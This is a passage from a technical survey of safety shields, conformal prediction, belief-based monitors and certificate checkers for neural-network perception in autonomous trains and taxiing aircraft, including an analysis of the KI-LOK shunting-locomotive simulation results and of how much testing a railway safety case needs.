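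To be 95% sure that all 20 sets contain the true state, a designer can divide the allowed 5% chance of a miss equally among the 20 images, which gives each image a miss rate of at most 0.25%. This works even if the misses are not independent, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

Such a low miss rate needs at least 399 calibration examples. With 399, the threshold is the score at position 400 × 0.9975 = 399, which is the highest score. With 398, the position rounds up to 399, but there are only 398 scores. The method then has to output every possible state, and the shield will probably allow no actions. For a ten-minute trip with one image per second, the minimum rises to 11,999 examples.

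The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. With 399 examples and a target of 0.0025, the true miss rate has about a one in seven chance of being more than twice the target. More examples reduce this risk.

The coverage is also an average over all states. If only 5% of the images show the locomotive close to a signal, where a miss is most dangerous, the sets could miss the true state in every one of those images and still reach 95% coverage overall.

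### When the controller changes the images

Conformal prediction requires calibration images and later images to be exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell the two groups apart from the images alone. A controller can break this condition even if the camera, the weather and the network stay the same, because its actions determine where the machine goes and therefore what the camera records.

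A cautious shield can weaken its own guarantee by changing the mix of images the camera takes. In an invented example, a locomotive's prediction sets contain the true distance to a signal in 98% of images taken far from it and 68% of those taken close to it. If 10% of the calibration images are close-ups, the overall coverage is 95%. The shield then makes the locomotive creep towards every signal, so half of its images are close-ups and the coverage falls to 83%.

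For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues have not proved that their shield is safe. They would like to prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, an action the shield allows has a risk of at most λ, assuming perfect perception from the next step onwards. Their calibration images come from robot positions chosen at random. They suggest collecting new images while the shield is running, recalibrating and repeating the process, but each recalibration changes the shield and so changes the images again. They leave the question of whether this process leads to a guarantee to future work.

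Calibrating each state separately would solve this problem, because it would no longer matter how often each state occurs. But it would take 399 examples for each of the 15 taxiing states, or 5,985 in total, which is more than the team collected for the entire experiment. It would also give no protection if the images themselves changed, for example because of rain or a new camera.

### Shields that remember

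The conformal shield uses only the current image and ignores the machine's earlier position and last action, which limit where it can be now. Suppose the locomotive is moving at speed 2, is known to be four or five cells from the signal, and holds its speed. One step later, it must be two or three cells away. If the next image gives the set {0, 1, 2}, the only distance that fits both is 2, and the shield can allow braking instead of getting stuck.

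The usual model for such problems is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller sees only an observation that depends on the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) uses this model to build a shield that keeps a list of all the states the machine could be in. After each action, the shield works out every state that could follow and removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if every list that might result is one from which the machine can stay safe.

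The designer of this shield has to know which transitions and observations can occur, but not their probabilities, because whether the machine can avoid an accident with certainty depends only on which states are possible. With this knowledge, the shield guarantees that the machine never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. If the task is only to avoid unsafe states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality.

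Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds. Without it, one learning program violated the safety rules an average of 3,153 times per world over 5,000 training episodes, and 1,023 times after training. With the shield, it had no violations. Switching the shield off suddenly partway through training led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while phasing it out gradually led to only 27 and 5. In one of the worlds, the program can also perform a scan that shortens the list of possible states, a useful alternative to braking when perception is uncertain.

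Requiring certainty becomes a problem when the observations come from a neural network. A network can output almost anything in almost any state, if only very rarely, so an observation rarely rules out any state and the list of possible states stays long. The shield also treats a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident the same as a certain accident. In Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing model, this shield could not guarantee safety from any starting point, and it left 91% of the runs stuck.

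### Shields over uncertain probabilities

A controller that knows how often the network makes each mistake can keep a probability for every state instead of a list of possible states. These probabilities are called a belief, and the controller updates them after every action and observation. The weakness of this approach is that the error rates are estimated from a limited number of labelled images. If the network makes no mistakes on 50 images of a state, its true error rate there could still be several per cent.

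Scarbro and Mangal therefore replace each error rate with an interval, using the exact Clopper–Pearson method. The railway sign checker, for example, accepted 2 of 30,619 wrong detections. If those detections had been independent, the 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate would run from about 1 to 24 in 100,000. A model with 16 states and 16 possible outputs has 256 such intervals. To be 95% sure that all of them contain the true rate, each can have at most a 1 in 5,120 chance of missing it, which makes the intervals wider.

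When the error rates are given as intervals, a range of beliefs could be correct. The shield computes the highest and lowest probability each state could have, and allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability β under every belief in that range.

Scarbro and Mangal work through a small example, which also fits the locomotive at speed 2. Suppose the signal is either two or three cells away, and the probability of three is between 40% and 60%. The network now reports three cells. It does so in 70% to 90% of cases when the distance really is three, and in 20% to 40% of cases when it is two. The lowest possible probability of three cells is then

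0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and the highest, calculated in the same way from the opposite ends of the intervals, is 87%. Holding speed is safe only at three cells. A shield with β = 0.5 would allow it and one with β = 0.6 would not.

With more states, the exact range becomes too complicated to track, so the program uses linear programming (a standard optimisation method) to compute a simpler, slightly larger range that contains it. The larger range may make the shield block a safe action, but the shield never allows an action that the exact calculation would block.

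### What the interval shield guarantees and achieves

The guarantee has two layers. With a chosen confidence, the labelled images give intervals that contain all the true error rates. If they do, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

(βγ)^H

where γ is the smallest probability that an action allowed by the ordinary shield keeps the machine in the safe region for one more step. In the experiments γ was 1. Unlike the coverage of a conformal shield, this bound does not depend on how often the machine visits each state, so the controller's choices cannot invalidate it. It does fail if rain or a new camera pushes the error rates outside their intervals.

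The bound is weak for long runs. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, it guarantees only a 36% chance of avoiding failure, while the taxiing aircraft avoided failure in 66% of the simulated runs. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require β = 0.9995, and few networks are good enough for a shield to allow many actions at that level.

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields with the same trained controller. For each shield, they tried a range of thresholds and picked the threshold with the fewest failures. The table shows the results for the taxiing task, here with error rates measured on real taxiing images, and for a grid world in which 50 states produce only three observations.

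| Shield | Taxiing: failed / stuck / safe | Grid world: failed / stuck / safe |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| List of possible states | 9% / 91% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52.5% / 31.5% |
| Range of beliefs | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 5.5% / 80.5% / 14% |

In the taxiing task, the shield with a range of beliefs had fewer failures and slightly more safe runs than the one with a single belief. In the grid world, it avoided many failures, but even more runs that would have been safe got stuck. The method was unnecessary for balancing a pole on a cart, where the observations identify the state so well that every shield tested completed at least 97% of the runs. It was impractical in a task with 344 states, where the range of beliefs was too slow to compute.

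The advantage in the taxiing task is less certain than it looks in the table. When the threshold rose from 0.90 to 0.95, failures increased from 25.5% to 34%, although a stricter shield should be safer. With 200 runs per setting, this could be chance. It could also be a side effect of the test, which replaces each blocked action with a random allowed one, so a stricter shield makes the aircraft steer more erratically. In another test with unfavourable error rates, the best setting for a single belief had 29.5% failures and 70% safe runs, while the range of beliefs had 27% failures and 53.5% safe runs. Most operators would probably prefer the single belief in that case.

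On the network outputs from the conformal experiment, the interval method, which tracks a range of beliefs, failed in 32% of runs, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%. The conformal shield at 99.5% coverage failed less often but completed only 2%. The comparison assumed that the images did not change, so it did not test the interval method's main theoretical advantage.

Updating a single belief took 9.4 microseconds in the taxiing task, and updating the range took 83 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for a locomotive that decides once a second, but the taxiing model has only 16 states. Scarbro and Mangal tested a faster version that tracks 500 sample beliefs instead of the whole range and takes 21 milliseconds. Its results fell between those of the other two methods on most measures, but it has no guarantee because the samples may miss the most dangerous belief.

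Scarbro and Mangal did not try adding a certificate checker to this method, but one would fit fairly easily. Each observation would combine the network's report with the checker's verdict, for example "permission, rejected", and the intervals would account for the checker's false-rejection and false-acceptance rates.

### Adjusting the controller's choices

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) changes how often the controller chooses each action, whereas the shields described so far either allow an action or block it. The designer writes rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9", and a neural network supplies the probability that there is an obstacle. If that probability is 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the controller's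 probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the locomotive is at speed 2, and the signal is three cells away with probability 60% and two cells away with probability 40%. The controller would hold speed with probability 80% and brake with probability 20%. Holding speed is safe with probability 60% and braking is always safe, so the shield lowers the probability of holding speed to 0.48 / 0.68, or about 71%. This raises the chance of a safe choice from 68% to 72%.

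This is a very small improvement for a situation where braking is certain to be safe. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded controller is always at least as safe as the original, judged by the shield's own rules and probabilities, but they don't prove any limit on the remaining risk. The method is better understood as a training aid. Because the shield is a smooth function, the learning program can calculate how to change the controller to make the shielded choices safer. An added penalty for unsafe choices pushes the controller in the same direction.

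In tests on two grid games and a car-racing game, the method had 51% fewer violations during training than an unshielded learner when the sensors were noisy, and 24.5% fewer than a conventional shield that rounded each sensor probability to 0 or 1. Rounding was harmful even though the sensors were more than 99% accurate. Both figures are for the shield and the penalty together, and there were more violations without the penalty.

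In the car-racing game, the conventional shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass beside the car but not the car's momentum, which the shield's model needed. Looking further ahead can help, but computation time rises steeply. In the Pac-Man-like game, evaluating the rules took 0.01 seconds for one step ahead, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

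### Building the verdicts into the controller

Designers can also use the verdicts earlier, when they construct the controller. Scarbro and colleagues mention DeepDECS, which Calinescu, Imrie and others published in 2024. This method verifies neural networks, measures their uncertainty, and uses the results to construct a controller automatically from a Markov model. The controller accounts for perception errors from the start, without a separate shield to correct it.

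The shunting locomotive shows how this could work with a certificate checker. The steering system can receive five inputs: an accepted stop signal, a rejected stop signal, an accepted permission signal, a rejected permission signal, or no signal. If it can respond to each by driving on, creeping or stopping, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible controllers. Given the error rates for each input, a program can calculate the risk and travel time of all 243 and discard every controller that is both slower and more dangerous than another. The engineer then picks one of the rest, perhaps one that creeps after a rejected permission signal and stops after a rejected stop signal.

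Such a controller needs almost no computing time during operation, but it is only as good as the error rates used to construct it. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes an extension, SADeepDECS, that periodically checks whether the images have changed. If they have, it retrains the network and computes new settings for the controller. A second copy of the components takes over after an update, so the robot does not have to stop. The retraining program becomes part of the trusted base, since a bad update could make a safe robot unsafe.

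### Comparing the methods

| Method | What must be true | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal shield (Scarbro and colleagues) | New images resemble the calibration images, including how often each state occurs | The set contains the true state with a chosen probability for each image; no proven limit for a whole run | Frequent stuck states at high coverage |
| List of possible states (Carr and colleagues) | The model contains every transition and observation that can occur | No unsafe state, for any length of run, if the start is safe enough | Blocks nearly everything when the network can make any mistake |
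| Range of beliefs (Scarbro and Mangal) | The model of the machine's movements is exact, and the error rates stay within their intervals | With a chosen confidence, safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H | 83 milliseconds per update with 16 states, impractical with 344 |
| Probabilistic logic shield (Yang and colleagues) | The safety rules and sensor probabilities are right | At least as safe as the controller without it | Computing time rises steeply with each step of lookahead |
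| Controller built from verdicts (DeepDECS) | The measured error rates and the Markov model are right | A calculated risk for the whole system | New construction whenever the error rates change |

For a slow locomotive, the simplest shield, which treats every rejected signal report as a stop signal, may well be the best. Braking is nearly always safe, so this shield avoids the danger of a false rejection without calibration or probabilities. However, it could cause many needless stops if the checker rejects up to 19% of correct detections. Taking a second image before braking would avoid some of these stops, as long as enough track is left to brake.

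Beliefs are more useful for aircraft and cars because these often have no single action that is safe in every possible state. Beliefs also offer some protection against false acceptances, which a worst-case rule cannot detect.

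## A train with both safeguards: the experiment and its result

When the certificate checker rejects a detection, the shunting locomotive's software discards it and continues as if the network had detected nothing. Gruteser and colleagues measured how this affects safety. In their demonstrator, a real detector and a real checker supply the perception events for the formal yard model, which also contains the shield. They ran the demonstrator 500 times in each of six settings. The runs ended in a dangerous situation 17% of the time with the shield alone and 37% of the time with both the shield and the checker.

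### One step of the simulation

The B model holds the true state of the yard, including the train's position and what each signal shows. The 2023 simulations used invented error probabilities. In 2024 the team replaced these with a YOLOv8 network, trained further on pictures of shunting signs, and connected it to the model through SimB. They could instead have measured the network's error rates and used those as probabilities, but running the network itself lets an engineer look at the picture on which it failed.

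The pictures come from several videos of the real track, sorted by place and by what the signal shows. Each step of a run goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random picture that fits the train's position and the current state of the signals. A signal becomes visible when the train is less than 10 distance units away, a figure the team chose freely.
2. The network looks for signals in the picture. In the settings with a checker, the checker then accepts or refuses each detection.
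3. If a detection remains, the model executes the matching event: a correct signal, a wrong stop signal or a wrong permission signal. The steering system then recalculates how far the train may go. If no detection remains, no event occurs, and the steering system keeps its previous information.
4. With a probability of 25%, something in the yard changes, such as a signal or a derailer. Otherwise the train moves forwards.

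The labels "correct" and "wrong" are possible only because the model includes the true state. On a real train, nobody could tell at that moment which of the events had occurred.

Each step contains either a signal change or a train movement, so the network always gets a new picture after a signal changes and before the train next moves. The train can therefore run past a signal that has just returned to stop only if perception fails at least once after the change.

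A run ends when a safety-critical situation occurs, when the train arrives at a stop signal, or when it reaches the end of the route. A run that ends at a stop signal counts as safe, even though the train has not completed its mission.

### The shield and the six settings

The shield has a map of all the signals and ignores any detection where the map has no signal. If the train comes to a mapped signal and perception has detected nothing there, the shield disables the train's movement events, so the train stops in front of the signal.

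The team ran the simulation with and without this shield. In each case, they applied the checker to no detections, to all detections, or to all detections except stop signals. The last variant, which they call NoStop, is meant to keep the checker from rejecting a real stop signal. The detection counts below are totals for 500 runs and include the false detections that the shield ignores.

| Shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance per run | False detections | Correct detections |
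|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | – |
| no | all except stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | – |
| no | all detections | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| yes | none | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| yes | all except stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| yes | all detections | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

### Perfect safety after six units

The two settings with 100% safe runs are useless because the train halts before it is close enough to any real signal to detect it. The network reports many stop signals that do not exist, and without a shield the train obeys the first one, halting after about 6 units. Each run therefore has one false detection, for a total of exactly 500.

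These trains also covered very little track. If the published distances are averages, 500 runs of 6.4 units add up to 3,200 units, which the shielded train covers in 13 runs. At its accident rate, it would get into about two dangerous situations in those 13 runs. Gruteser and colleagues measured distance because a train can avoid all danger by never moving.

Either safeguard gets the train moving, because the shield ignores stop signals that are not on the map and the checker rejects them. With the shield alone, the network still produces about 41 false detections per run and only 18 correct ones, but the train travels almost 248 units.

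Even the best setting in which the train still makes progress falls far short of the project's provisional target of 99.9% safe runs. Its share of dangerous runs, 17.2%, is 172 times the permitted 0.1%. The 2023 simulation met the target, but only with its invented detection rates.

The result also contrasts with Vu's highway experiments with the same tools, where a shield prevented more than 80% of the collisions. That shield got the other cars' positions directly from the simulator, while the locomotive's shield had to rely on a camera network.

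### Adding one safeguard to the other

Adding the checker to the shield reduced the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%, or 99 fewer safe runs out of 500. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 14 to 25 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The train also covered 13% less distance.

Adding the shield to the checker barely changed the number of dangerous runs, which was 184 with the checker alone and 185 with both. This is odd, because the shield should help in one common case. If a signal shows stop during the whole approach and the checker refuses every report of it, a train without the shield drives past. The shield should halt the train, because perception has detected nothing at a mapped position. Perhaps such approaches were rare in the experiment, or perhaps the shield held these trains back until the signal changed to permission, and they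 got into danger when it changed back. The paper does not discuss this comparison.

In the project's final report, published a month after the paper, Leuschel and colleagues describe the result more favourably. They write that the checker and a simple shield clearly increase the distance the locomotive covers safely, and that the shield reduces the effect of false refusals. The distance is greater with both safeguards than with neither, but it is greater still with the shield alone. The table does not support the second claim, although 500 runs per setting are too few to rule out an improvement of up to about 6 percentage points.

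### How a refused stop signal leads to an accident

SimB records every run, so the team could replay the dangerous ones in ProB. They traced the combination's bad result to a particular sequence of events. The distances in this example are invented.

| Distance to the signal | Signal shows | What perception passes on | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | permission | permission, accepted by the checker | the train moves |
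| 6 | permission | permission, accepted | the signal returns to stop |
| 6 | stop | nothing, because the checker refuses the correct stop report | the train moves |
| 4 | stop | nothing, for the same reason | the train moves |
| 2 | stop | nothing, for the same reason | the train runs past the signal |

In the third row, the network correctly detects the change and reports a stop signal. The checker rejects the report, so no event occurs in the model, and the steering system still has the permission from the previous step.

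The shield does not intervene either. Its rule blocks the train only if perception has detected nothing at the mapped position, and here perception has detected a permission signal. The rule does not require this detection to be recent. Once the train has read a signal, the shield no longer protects it against missing that signal later.

The same sequence can occur without a checker if the network misses the stop signal. Gruteser and colleagues name the network's misses as one reason dangerous runs are still common in general. The checker makes the sequence much more likely because it turns correct stop reports into misses. Suppose the network finds a stop signal in 70% of pictures and the train takes three more pictures before it reaches the signal. If the pictures are independent, the network has a 2.7% chance of missing the signal in all three. If a checker then rejects three quarters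 of the correct reports, a stop report gets through for only 17.5% of pictures, and the chance of three misses in a row rises to 56%.

### The checker refused mostly stop signals

The assumption of three quarters is consistent with the demonstrator's own counts, which suggest a refusal rate at least that high for stop signals. The rate was much lower in the tests on synthetic images, where the checker refused 9% to 19% of correct detections.

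With the shield and no checker, there were 9,155 correct detections. There were 8,929, or 2% fewer, when the checker tested everything except stop signals, and only 2,094 when it tested stop signals as well. The 6,835 detections lost between the last two settings must be mostly stop signals, because the settings differ only in whether the checker tests them. Even if all of the remaining 2,094 detections were stop signals, the checker would have refused 77% of the correct stop reports, or about 73% after allowing for the shorter distance in the last setting. If some of the 2,094 were permission signals, the true share is higher.

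This estimate is rough, because the runs in each setting ended at different places and the paper does not list detections by class. It is consistent with the team's observation that the checker has difficulty confirming correct stop signals in certain scenes, and with the checker's very narrow angle tolerance for level half-circles.

In the NoStop variant, the checker removes false permission signals and lets false stop signals through, yet the number of false detections hardly changed (20,993 compared with 20,611). So almost all the network's false detections were stop signals, which at worst halt the train for no reason. False permission signals, the dangerous errors for which a checker is most needed, must have been rare in this experiment. The checker therefore had far more opportunities to cause accidents than to prevent them. It would have looked more useful with a detector that often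 confused stop with permission.

### Leaving stop signals unchecked

With the shield on, exempting stop signals from the check raised the share of safe runs from 63.0% to 80.4%. The improvement is much too large to be chance and confirms that the refused stop reports caused most of the harm.

The variant still had 98 dangerous runs, compared with 86 for the shield alone. This difference does not establish that checking permission signals makes the train less safe. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 82.8% and 80.4% ranges from 2.4 points in favour of the variant to 7.2 points in favour of the shield alone. If both settings were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in three repetitions of the experiment. The team would need about 4,000 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.4 points.

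The exemption works only with the shield. Without a map, the train obeys every false stop signal that the checker no longer filters out, and halts after 6.1 units.

### What a better shield would do

Gruteser and colleagues plan to make the shield protect better against false negatives, but they do not say how. The failure suggests three changes, though these are inferences from the demonstrator's results. Apart from the NoStop variant, nobody has tested them on it.

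Detections should expire, because an old reading of a permission signal is no evidence that the signal still shows permission. If a reading lapsed after a few pictures without confirmation, the mapped position would again count as one where perception has detected nothing, and the shield's existing rule would stop the train. This would protect against the network's misses as well as the checker's refusals.

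Expiry can halt the train needlessly, because perception sometimes fails to confirm a signal that still shows permission. If the network finds the signal in 70% of pictures and the checker accepts 90% of those detections, perception confirms it in 63% of pictures. If readings lapse after three unconfirmed pictures, a given permission would lapse needlessly about 5% of the time. The train could continue after the next accepted report. A longer limit would cause fewer of these halts but would let the train travel farther on an outdated permission, so the limit should become shorter as the train approaches the signal.

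The shield should treat a stop report as a stop even when the checker refuses it. Most of the stop reports that the checker refused in this experiment were false, but it also refused about three quarters of the correct ones, so a refusal doesn't prove that the signal shows permission. The shield already ignores stop reports at places where the map has no signal, and obeying the rest has little effect on how far the trains travel. Trains in the NoStop variant covered 247.0 units, practically the same distance as those with the shield alone.

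These two changes fit into one guard. This is a sketch in the style of the earlier examples, not the project's code.

```
EVENT  pass_signal(s)
  WHEN the last accepted report for s is "permission"
  and  at most 3 pictures have followed that report
  and  none of those pictures produced a stop report for s,
       whether the checker accepted it or not
```

The designer also has to build the shield to handle the errors the checker makes. The project assigned false positives to the checker and false negatives to the shield. This division did not work because the shield covers only signals that perception has never detected, while the checker produces many false negatives in which a signal changes after the first reading.

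An engineer could probably have found this gap without a neural network. A permission reading, a signal change, a missing detection and a movement are enough to cause the accident. A model checker could search for such sequences in a small version of the yard that includes the shield's rules and an explicit event for a refused detection. The 2023 ProB verification already excludes this sequence, since it guarantees safety only if the train has read everything correctly directly before each forward move. The 2024 shield does not enforce that condition, though expiry would bring it closer to doing so.

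None of these changes would help if the network misclassified a stop signal as permission to proceed and the checker accepted that classification. They also leave the map in the trusted base.

### What the simulation leaves out

Several of the percentages depend on choices the team made for convenience, so the results are not estimates of any real locomotive's accident rate. Something in the yard changes in a quarter of all steps, so signals can return to stop in front of an approaching train far more often than they would in normal operation. If this happened rarely, every setting would have fewer dangerous runs, and false refusals would matter less relative to false permission signals. The order of the settings might also change.

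The detector is weak, partly by design. Leuschel and colleagues explain that they wanted a network that made mistakes so that they could try out their methods on it, and that very good results were not the main aim of its training. A better detector would send fewer false stop signals to the checker. The checker might still refuse just as many correct stop reports, because refusals depend on its specification as well as on the position of the box around the sign.

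The pictures are individual video frames, and Gruteser and colleagues say that they have not yet simulated real train rides. The demonstrator draws a new frame at random at each step, so a good picture often follows a bad one. On a real ride, the low sun or the branch that hides a signal in one frame is still there in the next. Long runs of misses should be more common than in the demonstrator, which may make its results too optimistic in this respect.

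The experiment also simplifies distances and braking. The detector does not measure how far away a signal is, so the program places every detection at a fixed distance ahead of the train. The paper does not explain how the shield matches such a detection to a position on the map. The simulated train stops as soon as its movement events are disabled, whereas a real locomotive needs room to brake. If a signal changes back to stop when a real train is already too close to brake in time, even perfect perception cannot prevent the overrun.

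Removing these limits requires a simulator that generates the camera picture from the state of the formal model. In a recorded video, the signals cannot react to the model and the train cannot stop. The team had some success with a commercial train simulator, but it was not designed for a model that jumps from one state to the next, and every run would have needed a new copy of the program. Car researchers have had CARLA, an open driving simulator, for years. The team found few such tools for railways, though several were under development.

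### Work since 2024

The project presented its tools at InnoTrans 2024, a railway trade fair in Berlin, where visitors could see the contours the checker had found in each picture next to the state of the formal model. The Düsseldorf group has since worked on the parts separately. Roßbach and Leuschel published their larger study of the checker, which did not include a shield, in 2025. They suggest braking or assuming a stop signal when a mapped sign is missing. This would prevent the failure in the demonstrator if the system applied the rule to every new picture, but not if one earlier detection were enough to satisfy it.

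The group has also applied certificate checking to another of the project's tasks, in which a network marks the rails in a camera image. The checker isolates the track the locomotive is on and calculates the angle of the curve, which can reveal that the network has the curve's direction wrong. In its final report of December 2024, the group described extending the method to other signs and objects as unpromising, but its 2025 paper lists other types of objects as future work.

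CLEARSY, the company behind the track-data rules described earlier, has built a similar checker with the International Union of Railways (UIC). CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a network that proposes the path of the track from camera images and a controller that checks the path's geometry, including the gauge, the curvature and whether the rails are parallel. UIC's presentation (2025) states that the train uses only validated paths for its decisions, so safety remains guaranteed even when the network is uncertain. The shunting experiment gives a reason to doubt this as a general claim, because rejecting bad outputs is enough only if the train does something safe when no valid output is left and does not keep using an old one.

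*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for cars, specifies the response in more detail. Several independent networks process the same scene, and a majority of them must confirm each object in a zone around the vehicle. If their measurements of an object differ by more than a hazard analysis permits, the monitor raises an alarm. The vehicle also has degraded modes, for example with a lower top speed and a different monitored zone. But a majority rule can fail in the same way as the checker. If only one of three networks detects a person, there is no majority, so the system must respond to a missing majority with caution rather than assume the road is empty.

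Other researchers have changed what the controller receives when perception is uncertain. Scarbro and colleagues' shield works with a set of possible states, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* replaces the reported state with the most dangerous one in a range. Both avoid the locomotive's mistake of treating a doubtful report as no report, but neither includes a certificate checker. Lecomte and Germain's 2026 paper on errors in track data cites the locomotive experiment. Their work could help with the map the shield depends on, but it does not extend the experiment. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the 500 runs with a shield that lets detections expire or obeys refused stop signals.

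## Estimating the remaining risk and arguing the safety case

Gruteser and colleagues made 500 runs per setting, which was enough to show that adding the checker did harm. Even if every run had ended well, 500 would have been too few to show that the train was safe. Showing that accidents are rare takes far more evidence than showing that they are common, and no practical number of runs is enough at the failure rates railways demand. Engineers therefore combine test runs with calculations and a structured argument about the design, called a safety case.

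### What failure-free runs prove

The calculation behind the 300 million miles without a fatality also applies to test runs. After n independent runs without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 500 such runs, the limit is 0.6%, six times the 0.1% that the KI-LOK project allowed.

Every failure during the test raises the number of runs needed. The table applies to the project's limit of 0.1%.

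| Failures observed | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The team has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs until the result looks good, the true confidence is lower than 95%.

Such a test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. A train with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

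Comparing two designs is easier, especially if both face the same starting positions, signal changes and images. Then only the runs that end differently matter. Suppose a new shield succeeds in 12 runs where the old one failed, and fails in 3 where the old one succeeded. If the shields were equally safe, each of these 15 runs would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about 3.5% of experiments. The new shield is therefore probably better, but the test does not show whether it is safe enough.

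### The railway target

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). A SIL 4 function may have a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, and each lower level allows a rate ten times higher. The upper limit for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use this SIL 3 limit as the target for a driverless freight train. They argue that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train hitting one. They found no figure for driverless trains in the railway standards they examined, but they expect any official figure to be no stricter than this limit.

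By the 3/n rule, showing that the system meets this target takes 30 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one locomotive would need about 3,400 years and a thousand would need more than three, and nobody could change the software during that time. A simulator can produce the hours much faster, but the result depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones, and no simulator is known to be accurate to one failure in ten million hours.

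Counting encounters is more helpful than counting hours, because a detector can miss an obstacle only when there is one. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice a day. The target then allows the detector to miss about 1.2 in a million encounters, and a test needs 2.5 million encounters without a miss. The encounters must also be independent, which rules out testing on a million pictures of the same few obstacles.

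### A table of mistakes in place of the detector

Engineers can measure the detector's mistakes on a moderate number of pictures and calculate how often those mistakes lead to an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, a table of true states against reported states. This is the matrix for the heading:

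| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network has a 67.5% chance of classifying its heading correctly and a 30.4% chance of classifying it as left. A second matrix covers five positions across the taxiway.

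These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a model that also contains the controller and the aircraft's movements. At each step, the model draws a reading for the true state, looks up the controller's response and moves the aircraft. The model checker PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, because the model contains only the table of the network's mistakes. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse the longest period studied.

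### A guard for the taxiing network

The team also added a runtime guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns that indicate a likely error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A program had derived rules for these patterns by comparing the network's internal values with its errors on 5,554 other images. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another picture. It aborts after ten rejected pictures in a row.

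| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position read correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading read correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |

According to the published counts, the guard removed 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong heading readings (34%), along with 840 of the 7,775 correct ones (11%). Some of those 840 may have been poor readings, since a heading can be several degrees off and still fall in the right class.

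Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting risks without listing the values, but we can calculate the risk for the first two moves from their published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Without the guard, misreadings make the controller turn right on the first move in 27% of cases, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. In 3.7% of those cases, it turns right again and exceeds the permitted angle. The total risk for the two moves is therefore about 1.0%. With the guard, the two probabilities fall to 24% and 1.8%, and the total risk falls to about 0.4%.

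A guard that removes a third of the wrong headings more than halves this risk, because it takes two mistakes to turn too far. We would not see this effect by counting only the detector's errors. Still, a risk of 0.4% after two moves is far too high for a real aircraft.

The accuracy of the calculated risk depends on the counts, which come from a limited number of images. The network never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images of left headings, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The team used a second tool, FACT, to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the risk of the whole system. Within two hours, FACT could handle only a very short run, and only after the team left out the mistakes that never occurred in the data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) instead builds the uncertainty into the perception model by combining confidence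 intervals for the detection rates with a formula for how detection changes with the system's state. Its case study is an emergency-braking system.

### Mistakes that last

In the taxiing model, as in the shunting-yard simulation, each picture is drawn independently, so bad light does not persist from one picture to the next. If each picture had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection by the guard, ten rejections in a row would occur about once in 30 million attempts. But if glare causes one rejection, the next picture will probably be rejected too, because the aircraft has barely moved. If strong glare is present 1% of the time and the guard rejects every picture taken in it, the chance of an abort is at least 1%.

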